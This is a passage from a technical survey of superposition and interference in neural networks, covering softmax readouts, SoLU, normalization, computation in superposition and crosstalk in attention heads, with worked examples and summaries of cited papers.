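A softmax can read several features from a single number. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an example with three on-or-off features, A, B and C, exactly one of which is present. The model stores A, B or C as x = 1, 2 or 3, respectively, and computes softmax(x, 3x − 3, 5x − 8).

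| Feature | x | Scores | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 0, −3 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 |
| B | 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| C | 3 | 3, 6, 7 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores by 100 makes the right answer almost certain in every row. The method works because, for a feature stored at the value a, the score equals

−(x − a)² + x² − x + 1

The last three terms are the same for every feature and cancel in the softmax, so the feature whose stored value is closest to x gets the highest probability. The squared terms also cancel, which is why each score can be linear in x.

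This representation is not linear, because doubling A's contribution would produce B, and adding A to B would produce C. A linear readout also cannot detect B, because its output would have to be higher at 2 than at both 1 and 3.

Anthropic found something similar in a one-layer language model trained to keep few neurons active and to pass only the neurons' outputs to the final layer. One neuron responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy", and no other active neuron distinguished the two. The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" when the neuron's activation was weak, and "acy" when it was strong. Penalizing active neurons can therefore replace overlapping directions with a code that is harder to interpret. Anthropic presented this as an early result from a severely limited model, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models.

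### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition by making the neurons in a layer compete. Their activation function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value:

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

In SoLU, large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). Inputs of 1, 0.2 and −0.2 give outputs of 0.57, 0.05 and −0.03, which raises the ratio of the signal to the positive crosstalk from 5 to 11. If the inputs are four times as large, the output ratio is about 120. SoLU also shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, since (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It therefore favors features that have their own neuron.

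Transformers with SoLU alone performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU closed almost all of this gap. With the LayerNorm, models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones whose size differed by no more than 5%.

To test interpretability, evaluators spent one or two minutes looking at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. With 64 layers, the gap narrowed to 42% versus 33%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU does not account for all of the improvement.

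The LayerNorm is also a reason to doubt that superposition fell as much as these figures suggest. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it gives short and long vectors the same length. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0), a feature on one neuron, and (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0), a feature spread over two, start out equally long. SoLU makes the second half as long as the first. LayerNorm then makes them equally long again, which undoes SoLU's penalty for spreading.

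LayerNorm cancels the denominator of the softmax because it is the same for every neuron. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, the result is the same as applying z × e^z to each neuron separately and then normalizing. Large inputs still grow relative to small ones in the same vector, but LayerNorm scales a vector whose values are all small back up to full size. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this lets features without their own neuron pass through as small activations.

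One author checked a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", using about a thousand examples. As expected, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. The recovery in performance is weaker evidence for superposition, because LayerNorm may also have made training easier.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure, because a neuron can respond to one feature when strongly active and to many others when weakly active. The need for a special activation function has also become less clear, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. However, sparsity does not guarantee that each neuron represents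 only one feature.

### What normalization does to crosstalk

In most transformers, a normalization layer rescales the activation vector before other layers use it. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their average, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as standard in modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Both LayerNorm and RMSNorm then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. This step is fixed and linear, so neighbouring weight matrices can absorb it.

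The centering step in LayerNorm is also linear. It removes the component of h along (1, 1, …, 1), which leaves one fewer dimension for storing features. Centering can create crosstalk because it makes perpendicular neuron axes overlap, as in the triangle of three features, though in m dimensions the new overlaps are only −1/m. It can also reduce crosstalk if two directions overlap mainly because both have a positive average. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) explains that a linear layer directly before a LayerNorm can do the centering itself, which leaves only the rescaling.

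Rescaling divides every readout from h by the same number. If the signal is 1 and the crosstalk 0.2, dividing by 2 gives 0.5 and 0.1, so the ratio stays at 5. A common rescaling therefore cannot separate them by itself. But it changes the effect of a later threshold. If s is the root mean square of h and the bias is −t, then

ReLU(z/s − t) = (1/s) ReLU(z − st)

The effective threshold on the original readout z is st, which rises with the size of h.

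For random feature directions, s, the root mean square of h that RMSNorm divides by, grows at the same rate as the crosstalk. With k active on-or-off features, the length of h is about √k, so s is about √(k/m), the same as the standard deviation of the crosstalk. After RMSNorm, crosstalk on absent features has a standard deviation of about 1 however many features are active, and the signal on an active feature is about √(m/k).

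The table uses 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The two thresholds are equivalent when 10 features are active.

| Active features | Threshold | False readings | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 without RMSNorm, or 4 with it | 0.3 | almost none |
| 60 | 0.4 without RMSNorm | about 500 | less than one |
| 60 | 4 with RMSNorm | 0.3 | about 28 |

RMSNorm keeps the number of false readings steady, but the model misses nearly half the active features when 60 are active. RMSNorm doesn't make the signal and crosstalk easier to tell apart.

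Normalization also makes perpendicular features affect one another. If only one feature is active and a second, perpendicular feature becomes active with the same value, the first one's normalized readout falls by 29% because h is longer. Each additional feature has a smaller effect when many are already active. Going from 10 to 11 lowers the normalized readouts of the original 10 by about 5%.

Normalization also removes absolute size, so a single feature gives the same normalized vector at strength 0.1 as at strength 1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness", because layers that take the normalized vector as input cannot detect the original vector's length.

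Batch normalization instead centers and rescales each coordinate using statistics from many examples. During training, these statistics come from the current batch. At evaluation, they are averages accumulated during training (*Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*, 2026). Batch normalization is then a fixed linear map plus a constant, so it can subtract the average crosstalk on a neuron but cannot raise the threshold when an input has unusually many active features.

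### Models with different normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm's input-dependent rescaling from four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalization layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. On a filtered set of text, the final losses were only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than those of the best comparison models. On unfiltered text, the largest model failed badly on a very small number of passages.

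These models can therefore handle whatever interference they contain without rescaling each input separately. But Baroni and colleagues penalized variation in the standard deviation across tokens, which trained the models to keep it steady themselves. The models had also learned their features with LayerNorm in place. The experiment compared losses and interpretability methods but did not measure feature overlaps or crosstalk, so it cannot show whether normalization changes how much superposition a model learns.

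Tests in small vision models were designed to examine interference more directly, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to the end of each block in several image classifiers. They expected accuracy to fall most in networks that depend on interference.

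| Network design | Normalization in the original block | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and V3 | batch | nearly 50% |
| MobileNetV2 and V3 | layer | 17% |
| MobileNeXt | batch | 42% |
| MobileNeXt | layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | layer | about 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that batch normalization amplifies interference. Accuracy did fall more with batch normalization in every design, though the size of the fall also depended heavily on the design. But the added module changes everything a block contributes, so accuracy may have fallen for reasons other than the removal of interference. Hollard and colleagues measure interference by the alignment between feature maps (the grids of activations in each channel), which does not identify which features cause crosstalk. By that measure, the feature maps in MobileNetV3 were mostly close to perpendicular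 before the change and became more aligned after it, the opposite of what one would expect if SoLU had simply removed interference.

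## Interference in computation across several layers

A layer in the middle of a network reads features from a vector that contains crosstalk, computes new features from the readings, and writes the results into another shared vector. Any error left in the results becomes part of the next layer's input.

Suppose a linear layer reads 10,000 on-or-off features from 1,000 dimensions and rewrites them along new random directions in another 1,000 dimensions. With 10 features active, the crosstalk on each reading again has variance 0.01. The layer writes all 10,000 of these errors into the new vector, just as it would write weakly active features. Their total squared length is about 100, compared with 10 for the real features, and they add 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the variance of every reading in the second vector. In general, rewriting n features with k active in m dimensions adds a variance of about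 nk/m². After one more such layer, the total variance is about 1.3 and the crosstalk is larger than the signal.

A linear layer can avoid this growth by passing h on unchanged, but it cannot remove the crosstalk. Composing linear maps gives another linear map, so the limits on linear readouts apply at any depth.

A threshold can remove small errors completely. For on-or-off features, the function

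2 ReLU(z − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.75)

turns every reading below 0.25 into 0 and every reading above 0.75 into 1. But it needs two neurons per feature, or 20,000 neurons in a layer that has 1,000. To compute in superposition, a network has to clean up its errors with neurons that many features share.

### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can find such a solution. Their network had to output the absolute value of each feature, with feature values between −1 and 1:

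h = ReLU(W_1 x), y = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

Two hidden neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. The main experiment had 100 features of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features two neurons of their own.

When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons each responded to many of the less important features, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from one feature, while its weaker activations come from several.

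Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features could share a neuron in a model with only a little superposition. Suppose the neuron handles positive values of feature A and negative values of feature B. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1, either feature produces a full-sized false output for the other. The trained network instead used unequal weights, for example input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. With these weights, A interferes strongly with B, but B hardly interferes with A.

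A second neuron suppresses the strong interference by inhibiting B's output when A is positive. For the table, we assume that this neuron subtracts five times A's value.

| Input | Correct outputs for A and B | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| B = −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 1 |
| A = 1 and B = −1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.25, 5 | 1.25, 0 |

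In the first row, the inhibition takes B's output from 4 to −1, and the output ReLU replaces this with 0. The inhibition does not have to match the interference exactly, because the ReLU removes any excess. However, the inhibition also makes the network miss B when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

Using two neurons only for this would have no advantage, since they could handle A and B separately without error. The arrangement is useful only if the inhibiting neuron also has another function. Elhage and colleagues could not explain a few of the remaining weights, which they believed acted as small conditional biases.

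### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents networks designed for a larger task called Universal AND. Given n on-or-off features, at most k of them active, the network must compute for every pair whether both are active. One neuron can do this for a single pair with ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), but using one neuron per pair for 10,000 features would require about 50 million neurons.

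In one construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair of features, we average the neurons that receive both.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each receives a random tenth of the 10,000 features. Every pair then shares about 100 neurons. With three active features, the average readings are:

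- 1.1 if both members of the pair are active
- 0.2 if one member is active
- 0.03 if neither is active

The excess comes from other active features that happen to feed the same neurons. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps the readings close to these values, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for all 50 million pairs on a typical input.

The theory requires every reading to be within a tolerance ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. A threshold that separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it isn't enough, because the gap between the two groups could be extremely small. Hänni and colleagues proved that two features can each be separable in this weaker sense even though no ReLU layer makes their AND separable.

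If every input feature has its own coordinate, the required width for a fixed k grows only as a power of log n, divided by ε². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √n/ε². These growth rates are of little use for estimating practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ n, the logarithmic factor in the first bound, is about 25 billion for a million features.

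Errors can grow exponentially across many such layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate these layers with correction layers. A correction layer takes a vector whose readings have errors of up to about 1/√m and returns the same features with much smaller errors, for up to about m^1.5 features. A network of width about n^(2/3) k² can then imitate a logical circuit with n features per layer, using two network layers for each circuit layer, though it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this deep construction is only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

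A layer with random weights also makes all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error of about 1/√m. A successful probe for a combination of two features is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that combination, or even that it learned to compute it.

### Rounding the code

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, remove the error entirely after each step. In their simplest task, a permutation, the network must move every feature to another feature's place in the code, and at most two features are active at once.

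1. Each feature has a random set of neurons, and an active feature adds 1 to each of them. Without errors, every neuron's value is therefore a whole number.
2. One m-by-m matrix decodes the features, permutes them and encodes them again. The three operations are multiplied together in advance, so the n separate readings never need neurons of their own.
3. Decoding errors shift each neuron's value by at most about n/m², apart from logarithmic factors. If m is at least about √n log n, the shift is less than 1/4.
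4. A few ReLU layers with biases round the neurons to the correct values.

The rounding therefore needs neurons for the m coordinates of the code, not for the n features. The next step starts without error, so a network can chain any number of steps.

For pairwise ANDs, Adler and Shavit assign each output its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to those neurons, again with a bias of −1. Inputs that belong to many ANDs need a different method because the sets of neurons receiving them would overlap too much. The complete network needs a width of about √N log N to compute N requested ANDs. Allowing k active features multiplies this width by about k 2^k log n, so the required width grows quickly with k.

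### Why computing needs more width than storing

A stored vector only has to identify the few features active on one input, whereas a network's weights have to specify which function the network computes, and there are far more possible functions than sets of active features.

Adler and Shavit derive a lower bound from this by counting. A list of N different ANDs can be ordered in N! ways, and each order requires a different set of weights, so the weights must encode at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log₂ N. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds a number of bits proportional to m², so m must grow at least as fast as √(N log N). Their proof gives the same growth even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, provided the fraction is below one half.

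Specifying the order alone of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits, and a single matrix of 8-bit weights needs a width of about 1,520 to hold them. Storing a million features takes only about 310 dimensions by Vompa's formula, with two active features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. For a billion, computing needs a width of about 60,000, and storing takes about 420 dimensions.

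The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any such list. A single function can need much less. Hänni and colleagues can compute all pairs with a smaller width because their list of pairs is fixed, so the weights don't have to encode a choice among N! orders.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found sharper limits for a related problem. It gives every AND its own output unit and works out how wide the shared vector must be. The reading for a pair is the sum of its two feature readings, so without crosstalk it is 0, 1 or 2. Pairs with one active member far outnumber pairs with two, so false positives are the greater risk. When log k is much smaller than log n, raising the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 reduces the required width from 8k ln n to 2k ln n.

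For 10 active features out of 10,000, the leading formulas give a best threshold of 1.6 and a width of about 1,150, compared with 1,660 at a threshold of 1.5. These figures are only a rough guide because the formulas assume very large numbers. The widths are chosen so that every output is correct with high probability. Making the average number of errors approach zero can take twice the width, because many ANDs use the same feature readings and one unusually bad reading can cause many errors at once.

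### The dispute over compressed computation

None of these constructions guarantees that training will find a similar solution. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found one in a trained network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons, which had to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. Computing 50 of them exactly and ignoring the rest gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

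Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the architecture. The network first wrote the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection added this vector to the neurons' output. The directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection carried crosstalk into the answer. Training therefore rewarded the neurons for cancelling the crosstalk as well as for computing ReLUs. The task is equivalent to fitting

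y = ReLU(x) + Mx

with an ordinary hidden layer, where the matrix M contains the crosstalk with its sign reversed.

The advantage on sparse inputs disappeared when M was set to zero. A network trained with M also returned to the naive loss as soon as Bhagat and colleagues continued training it without M. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased, up to about 0.03. A solution built by hand from M beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars.

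The rank argument for linear autoencoders explains why M was necessary. The network has no biases, so when only one feature is active, its output is proportional to that feature's value. The outputs for each of the 100 features at the value 1 form a 100-by-100 matrix of rank at most 50. Its total squared error is therefore at least 50, the same as the error from ignoring half the features. The absolute-value network could do better because its output ReLU removed false readings, but this network has no output ReLU.

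*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* supports the original interpretation for a modified task, in which the network has no residual connection and trains on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, the network still computed only half the features. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without superposition.

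Each feature activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the network's largest output was always the second feature. The sets resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but this network computes graded values in one layer and does not correct errors.

The rank argument still applies to this network. Its reduced slope of 0.81 implies a total squared error of at least 69 on the 100 single-feature inputs, compared with 50 for the naive solution. But most of this error is small leaks into inactive outputs. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.0001 to a fourth-power loss, while missing a feature of value 1 adds 1. Whether the network shares its neurons therefore depends on how heavily the training loss penalizes many small errors.

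Other small networks show parts of the designed mechanisms. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied networks trained on pairwise ANDs and found neurons grouped by output, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

### Do language models damp small errors?

If a language model corrects interference, small disturbances to its activations should fade in later layers. A random disturbance slightly changes the readings of many absent features, and thresholds can remove most of those changes.

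*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* uses pairs of texts that differ only in their last token. For each pair, the researchers gradually changed an early activation vector in GPT-2 Large from its value on the first text to its value on the second. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, switched abruptly, and then stayed nearly constant. These flat stretches are called activation plateaus. For other pairs, the output changed almost linearly.

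The plateaus became flatter as more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in the version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so they don't require LayerNorm's input-dependent rescaling.

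These results are consistent with neurons correcting errors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports another result that fits this explanation. Plateaus surround activations that the model produces on real text, but they do not surround random points drawn from the same overall distribution.

However, plateaus could have other causes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and suggested that the flat regions may correspond to differences in meaning. A model choosing between two interpretations could switch abruptly between them even without superposition. Networks may also be less sensitive near the kind of data they were trained on.

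A more specific prediction of error correction is that models should damp disturbances along feature directions less than disturbances along other directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation vector towards a candidate feature direction, such as one for gender or wealth, and measured how far it had to turn before the output near the end of the model changed substantially. They repeated the test with mixtures of two directions.

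They modeled the response as depending on

a_1 |v_1|^q + a_2 |v_2|^q

where v_1 and v_2 are the parts of the disturbance along the two directions and a_1 and a_2 are the model's sensitivities to them. If q = 2, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either direction alone. If q is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, because each part is smaller and the model damps small parts more strongly.

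The exponent was about 2.3 for directions found by comparing matched texts, such as sentences with "he" and "she". It was lower, but still above 2, for sparse autoencoder directions and for directions chosen because the model was sensitive to them. It was about 2 for random directions and principal components. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from them.

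The effect is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% larger than a disturbance along one direction to produce the same response. The effect is also only indirect evidence for superposition, because separate thresholds on perpendicular features would raise the exponent too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a response with q = 2 cannot favor more directions than the layer has dimensions, and that a higher exponent removes this limit. But they tested a few dozen candidate directions in layers with thousands of dimensions, so their results do not show that a layer protects more features than it has dimensions.

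## Interference in attention scores

An attention layer in a transformer compares the activation vectors of two tokens, so crosstalk can come from both vectors, whereas a neuron takes only one vector as input at a time.

The layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the activation vector by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query, which works like a search term, and by another, W_K, to get a key, which works like a label. The attention score is the inner product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key. A softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much the head copies from each token.

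### Scores as sums of feature pairs

Suppose the token with the query has feature values x_i and the token with the key has feature values y_j. Both activation vectors are sums of feature directions, so the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = (1/√d) Σ_i Σ_j x_i y_j (W_Q w_i) · (W_K w_j)

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this formula for sparse autoencoder directions, with some extra bias terms. If each token has 10 active features, the sum has 100 terms, and the head may need only one of them.

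*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of sum to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" in a text about "Aunt Mary Sue". Two pairs of features raised the attention score of "Sue". The query's "Mary" feature matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little, so the two matches interfered little with each other.

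A head that detects a single pair of features, A in the query and B in the key, needs only one dimension. Its score is the readout of A multiplied by the readout of B. With 768 dimensions and 10 other active features in random directions, each readout has crosstalk of about 0.11. The score is about 1 if both features are present, typically 0.11 in size if only A is present, and 0.01 if neither is. Multiplication suppresses crosstalk when both features are absent, but not when one is present.

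Heads that handle many pairs have a harder task, because queries and keys have far fewer dimensions than activation vectors. In the smallest GPT-2 model, activation vectors have 768 dimensions and each head's queries and keys have 64. Random directions typically overlap by 0.04 in 768 dimensions and 0.125 in 64. Directions that are perpendicular in the larger space can also overlap when projected into the smaller one.

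### Storing relations as random signatures

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) uses a task with known answers to study how many relations a layer can hold. There are n items, each with a fixed embedding of m numbers, and a list of relations such as "item 3 points to item 17". The layer receives any selection of items and must find which of the others in the selection each item points to. The paper measures the resources the layer needs by the total key dimension, which is the number of heads H times the width d of each.

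In the simplest case, every item has its own dimension, points to one target, and is the target of one item. A single head can then store all the relations:

1. Give every item a random signature of d entries, each 1 or −1.
2. Use an item's own signature as its key and its target's signature as its query.
3. For a true match, the two signatures are identical, so their inner product is exactly d.
4. For a false match, the inner product is a sum of d random signs. It averages zero and has a typical size of √d.
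5. Accept a match if the inner product is above d/2.

With d = 64 and a threshold of 32, true matches score 64 and false matches typically score within 8 of zero. Of the 999,000 possible false matches among 1,000 items, about 12 exceed the threshold. With d = 128, the expected number falls to about 0.002. The required width grows only logarithmically with the number of items. The same weights work for any subset of the items, since leaving items out only removes possible false matches.

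### Why several small heads beat one large head

When n is greater than m, the embeddings overlap. The head first has to estimate which item it is reading by taking the inner product of the embedding with the embedding of each item it handles. The result is 1 for the correct item and a leak of about 1/√m for each of the others. The query and the key therefore each contain the right signature plus weak copies of many wrong ones.

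If a head handles B items, the leaked signatures have a total squared length of about B/m times that of the correct one. The largest source of noise is the product of the leaks in the query and the key, which has a typical size of

(B/m) √d

A true match scores d, so d must grow with (B/m)². With the logarithmic factor that covers all possible false matches, a single head handling all n items needs a width of about (n/m)² log n. If the items are instead split among n/m heads, with m items each, B/m is 1 and each head needs a width of only about log n, for a total of about (n/m) log n.

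For example, with 8,000 items in 1,000 dimensions and a total key dimension of 1,024, a single head gives true matches a score of about 1,024 and false matches scores with a typical magnitude of about 300. With eight heads of width 128, a true match scores 128, and the typical magnitude for false matches is at most 24. The signal-to-noise ratio rises from 3.4 to more than 5, even though each item still has only one target.

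This advantage requires combining the heads' scores nonlinearly. Adler uses the highest score from any head. If the scores were added, the heads would be equivalent to one large head. The comparison also covers only this construction, so a single head designed differently might do better.

No design can do much better than the multi-head construction as n grows. By the counting argument that Adler and Shavit used for networks of neurons, the total key dimension for R relations must grow at least as fast as

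(R/m) log(n²/R)

With one target per item, R = n, and the bound grows at the same rate as the construction. But for particular sizes, the bound can be very loose. Specifying 8,000 relations among 8,000 items takes about 115,000 bits, so with 8-bit weights and 1,000 dimensions, the counting argument rules out only total key dimensions of 7 or less.

Adler trained layers on this task with 64 to 512 items, 16 to 64 dimensions and selections of 16 items to find the smallest total key dimension at which the layer made almost no errors. Performance rose from poor to nearly perfect over a narrow range of key dimensions, and the minimum was almost proportional to (n/m) log n (R² = 0.94). The best number of heads rose with n/m, and their widths were between 5 and 24. A single head often failed at every width tested, for example with 256 items in 32 dimensions. When items had several targets, the minimum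 depended on the number of relations, not the number of items.

A more realistic test used a full transformer layer with GPT-2's embeddings for 6,144 tokens. The layer had learned a fixed successor for every token. Given a query token and 16 pairs of tokens, it had to find the pair containing the successor and output the other member. Each pair occupied one position, so the layer never needed to attend to two positions at once. With several heads, accuracy approached 100% as the total key dimension rose to 512. With one head and a key dimension of 256 or more, many runs scored close to zero and the others plateaued at about 81%.

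The runs near zero suggest that a single head is also harder to train, so interference may not explain the whole gap. Heads can also be too narrow, so splitting a total width of only 64 among eight heads could be counterproductive.

### Softmax as a filter by competition

Ordinary attention has no fixed threshold like d/2. Each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. If a target has a score of s and N distractors have a score of 0, the target receives

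e^s / (e^s + N)

of the attention. To receive 99%, it needs a score of ln(99N).

| Distractors at score 0 | Score needed for 99% | Attention on a target with score 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.8 | 99.7% |
| 99 | 9.2 | 97% |
| 999 | 11.5 | 75% |
| 9,999 | 13.8 | 23% |

If 999 distractors each score 0, the target needs a score of about 11.5 to receive 99% of the attention. Every tenfold increase in the number of distractors raises the required score by about 2.3, so a match that is strong enough in a short text can be too weak in a long one.

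As with softmax outputs, crosstalk in attention scores matters only if it differs between tokens. These differences make the target token harder to pick out, because raising a distractor's score increases its exponential by more than lowering the score by the same amount decreases it. If the distractors' scores are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, the target's score must be about σ²/2 higher than if every distractor scored 0. With 999 distractors, the target needs a score of about 12 at σ = 1 and 16 at σ = 3 to receive 99% of the attention.

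After division by √d, where d is the width of the signatures, a true match scores √d and false ones have a standard deviation of 1. For the target to receive 99% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, √d must be about 12, so the signatures must be about 144 wide. At a width of 64, the target receives only about 64%. In general, d must grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of tokens. Adler's softmax construction therefore needs a total width of about (n/m)(log n)², one logarithmic factor more than with a fixed threshold. His trained softmax layers also needed a larger total width, and several heads still performed better than one whenever the embeddings were compressed.

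Competition also makes it harder for a head's weights to show that no token matches, because they always add up to 1. With no match, a head gives each token a negligible weight of about 0.1% in a 1,000-token text, but 10% in a 10-token text. Adding the weights from eight such heads in the 10-token text gives every token a total of 80%, even though none matches. Adler's guarantee therefore requires the text to be long compared with the number of heads.

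### Linear attention

Linear attention leaves out the exponential function and weights each token directly by its score, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Without the exponential, unwanted terms add up as they do in a linear autoencoder.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculated how much this interference matters when a head retrieves the information stored with one of N random keys. They compared the squared length of the noise in the result with that of the signal. The last column is for 1,000 keys of width 64.

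| Function applied to the score | Noise relative to signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear attention) | N/d | 15.6 |
| ReLU | N/(2d) | 7.8 |
| Exponential (softmax attention) | N e^(−2(√d − 1)) | 0.0008 |

A ReLU only halves the noise, as it does for absent features in an autoencoder. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 would take 100,000 dimensions with linear attention but about 46 with the exponential. This measure is more lenient than requiring 99% of the attention, because small contributions from many unrelated tokens partly cancel.

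The calculation suggests that linear attention should benefit from wide heads, while softmax attention can work well with its dimensions split among many narrow ones. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in models the size of the smallest GPT-2, where merging all the heads into one improved the linear version and made the exponential version worse. But ordinary text often requires attention to several tokens at once, which also favors multiple heads, so Adler's single-target tasks are better evidence that interference matters.

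### More feature pairs than key dimensions

A trained attention head may have to match more pairs of features than it has dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single head that had to find the one item out of 16 whose two hidden codes matched the query. When the two codes together had no more numbers than the head had dimensions, each number in the query interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key. When they had more, it also interacted with other numbers. Accuracy was still 99% in most settings, but fell to about 85% for continuous codes in a head with 8 dimensions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression possible because the item with the highest score gets most of the attention, though they did not test that explanation separately.

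In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied which feature pairs an attention head confuses. They added a head to the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and trained the two together. The head had to attend to a token when particular pairs of features were present, such as A in the query and B in the key.

Singular value decomposition splits the matrix W_QᵀW_K into at most d separate channels. Each channel multiplies the query token's component along one singular vector by the key token's component along another, then scales the product. The query directions of different channels are perpendicular, and so are the key directions.

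With enough channels, the model gave each pair its own channel. Features that the head used also became perpendicular to all the others, even with 20 features in 10 dimensions. The unused features shared the remaining space. Attention can therefore change which features the autoencoder stores in superposition.

Franco and colleagues then gave a head with 5 dimensions up to 10 pairs, and one with 10 dimensions up to 20 pairs. The pairs had different target scores, so some mattered more than others. Pairs with high targets kept their own channels, while those with the lowest targets mostly shared the weakest channel, so the overlap was concentrated there rather than spread across the head.

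Pairs in the same channel can get mixed up. If A should match B and C should match D, a shared channel can compute

(x_A + x_C)(y_B + y_D)

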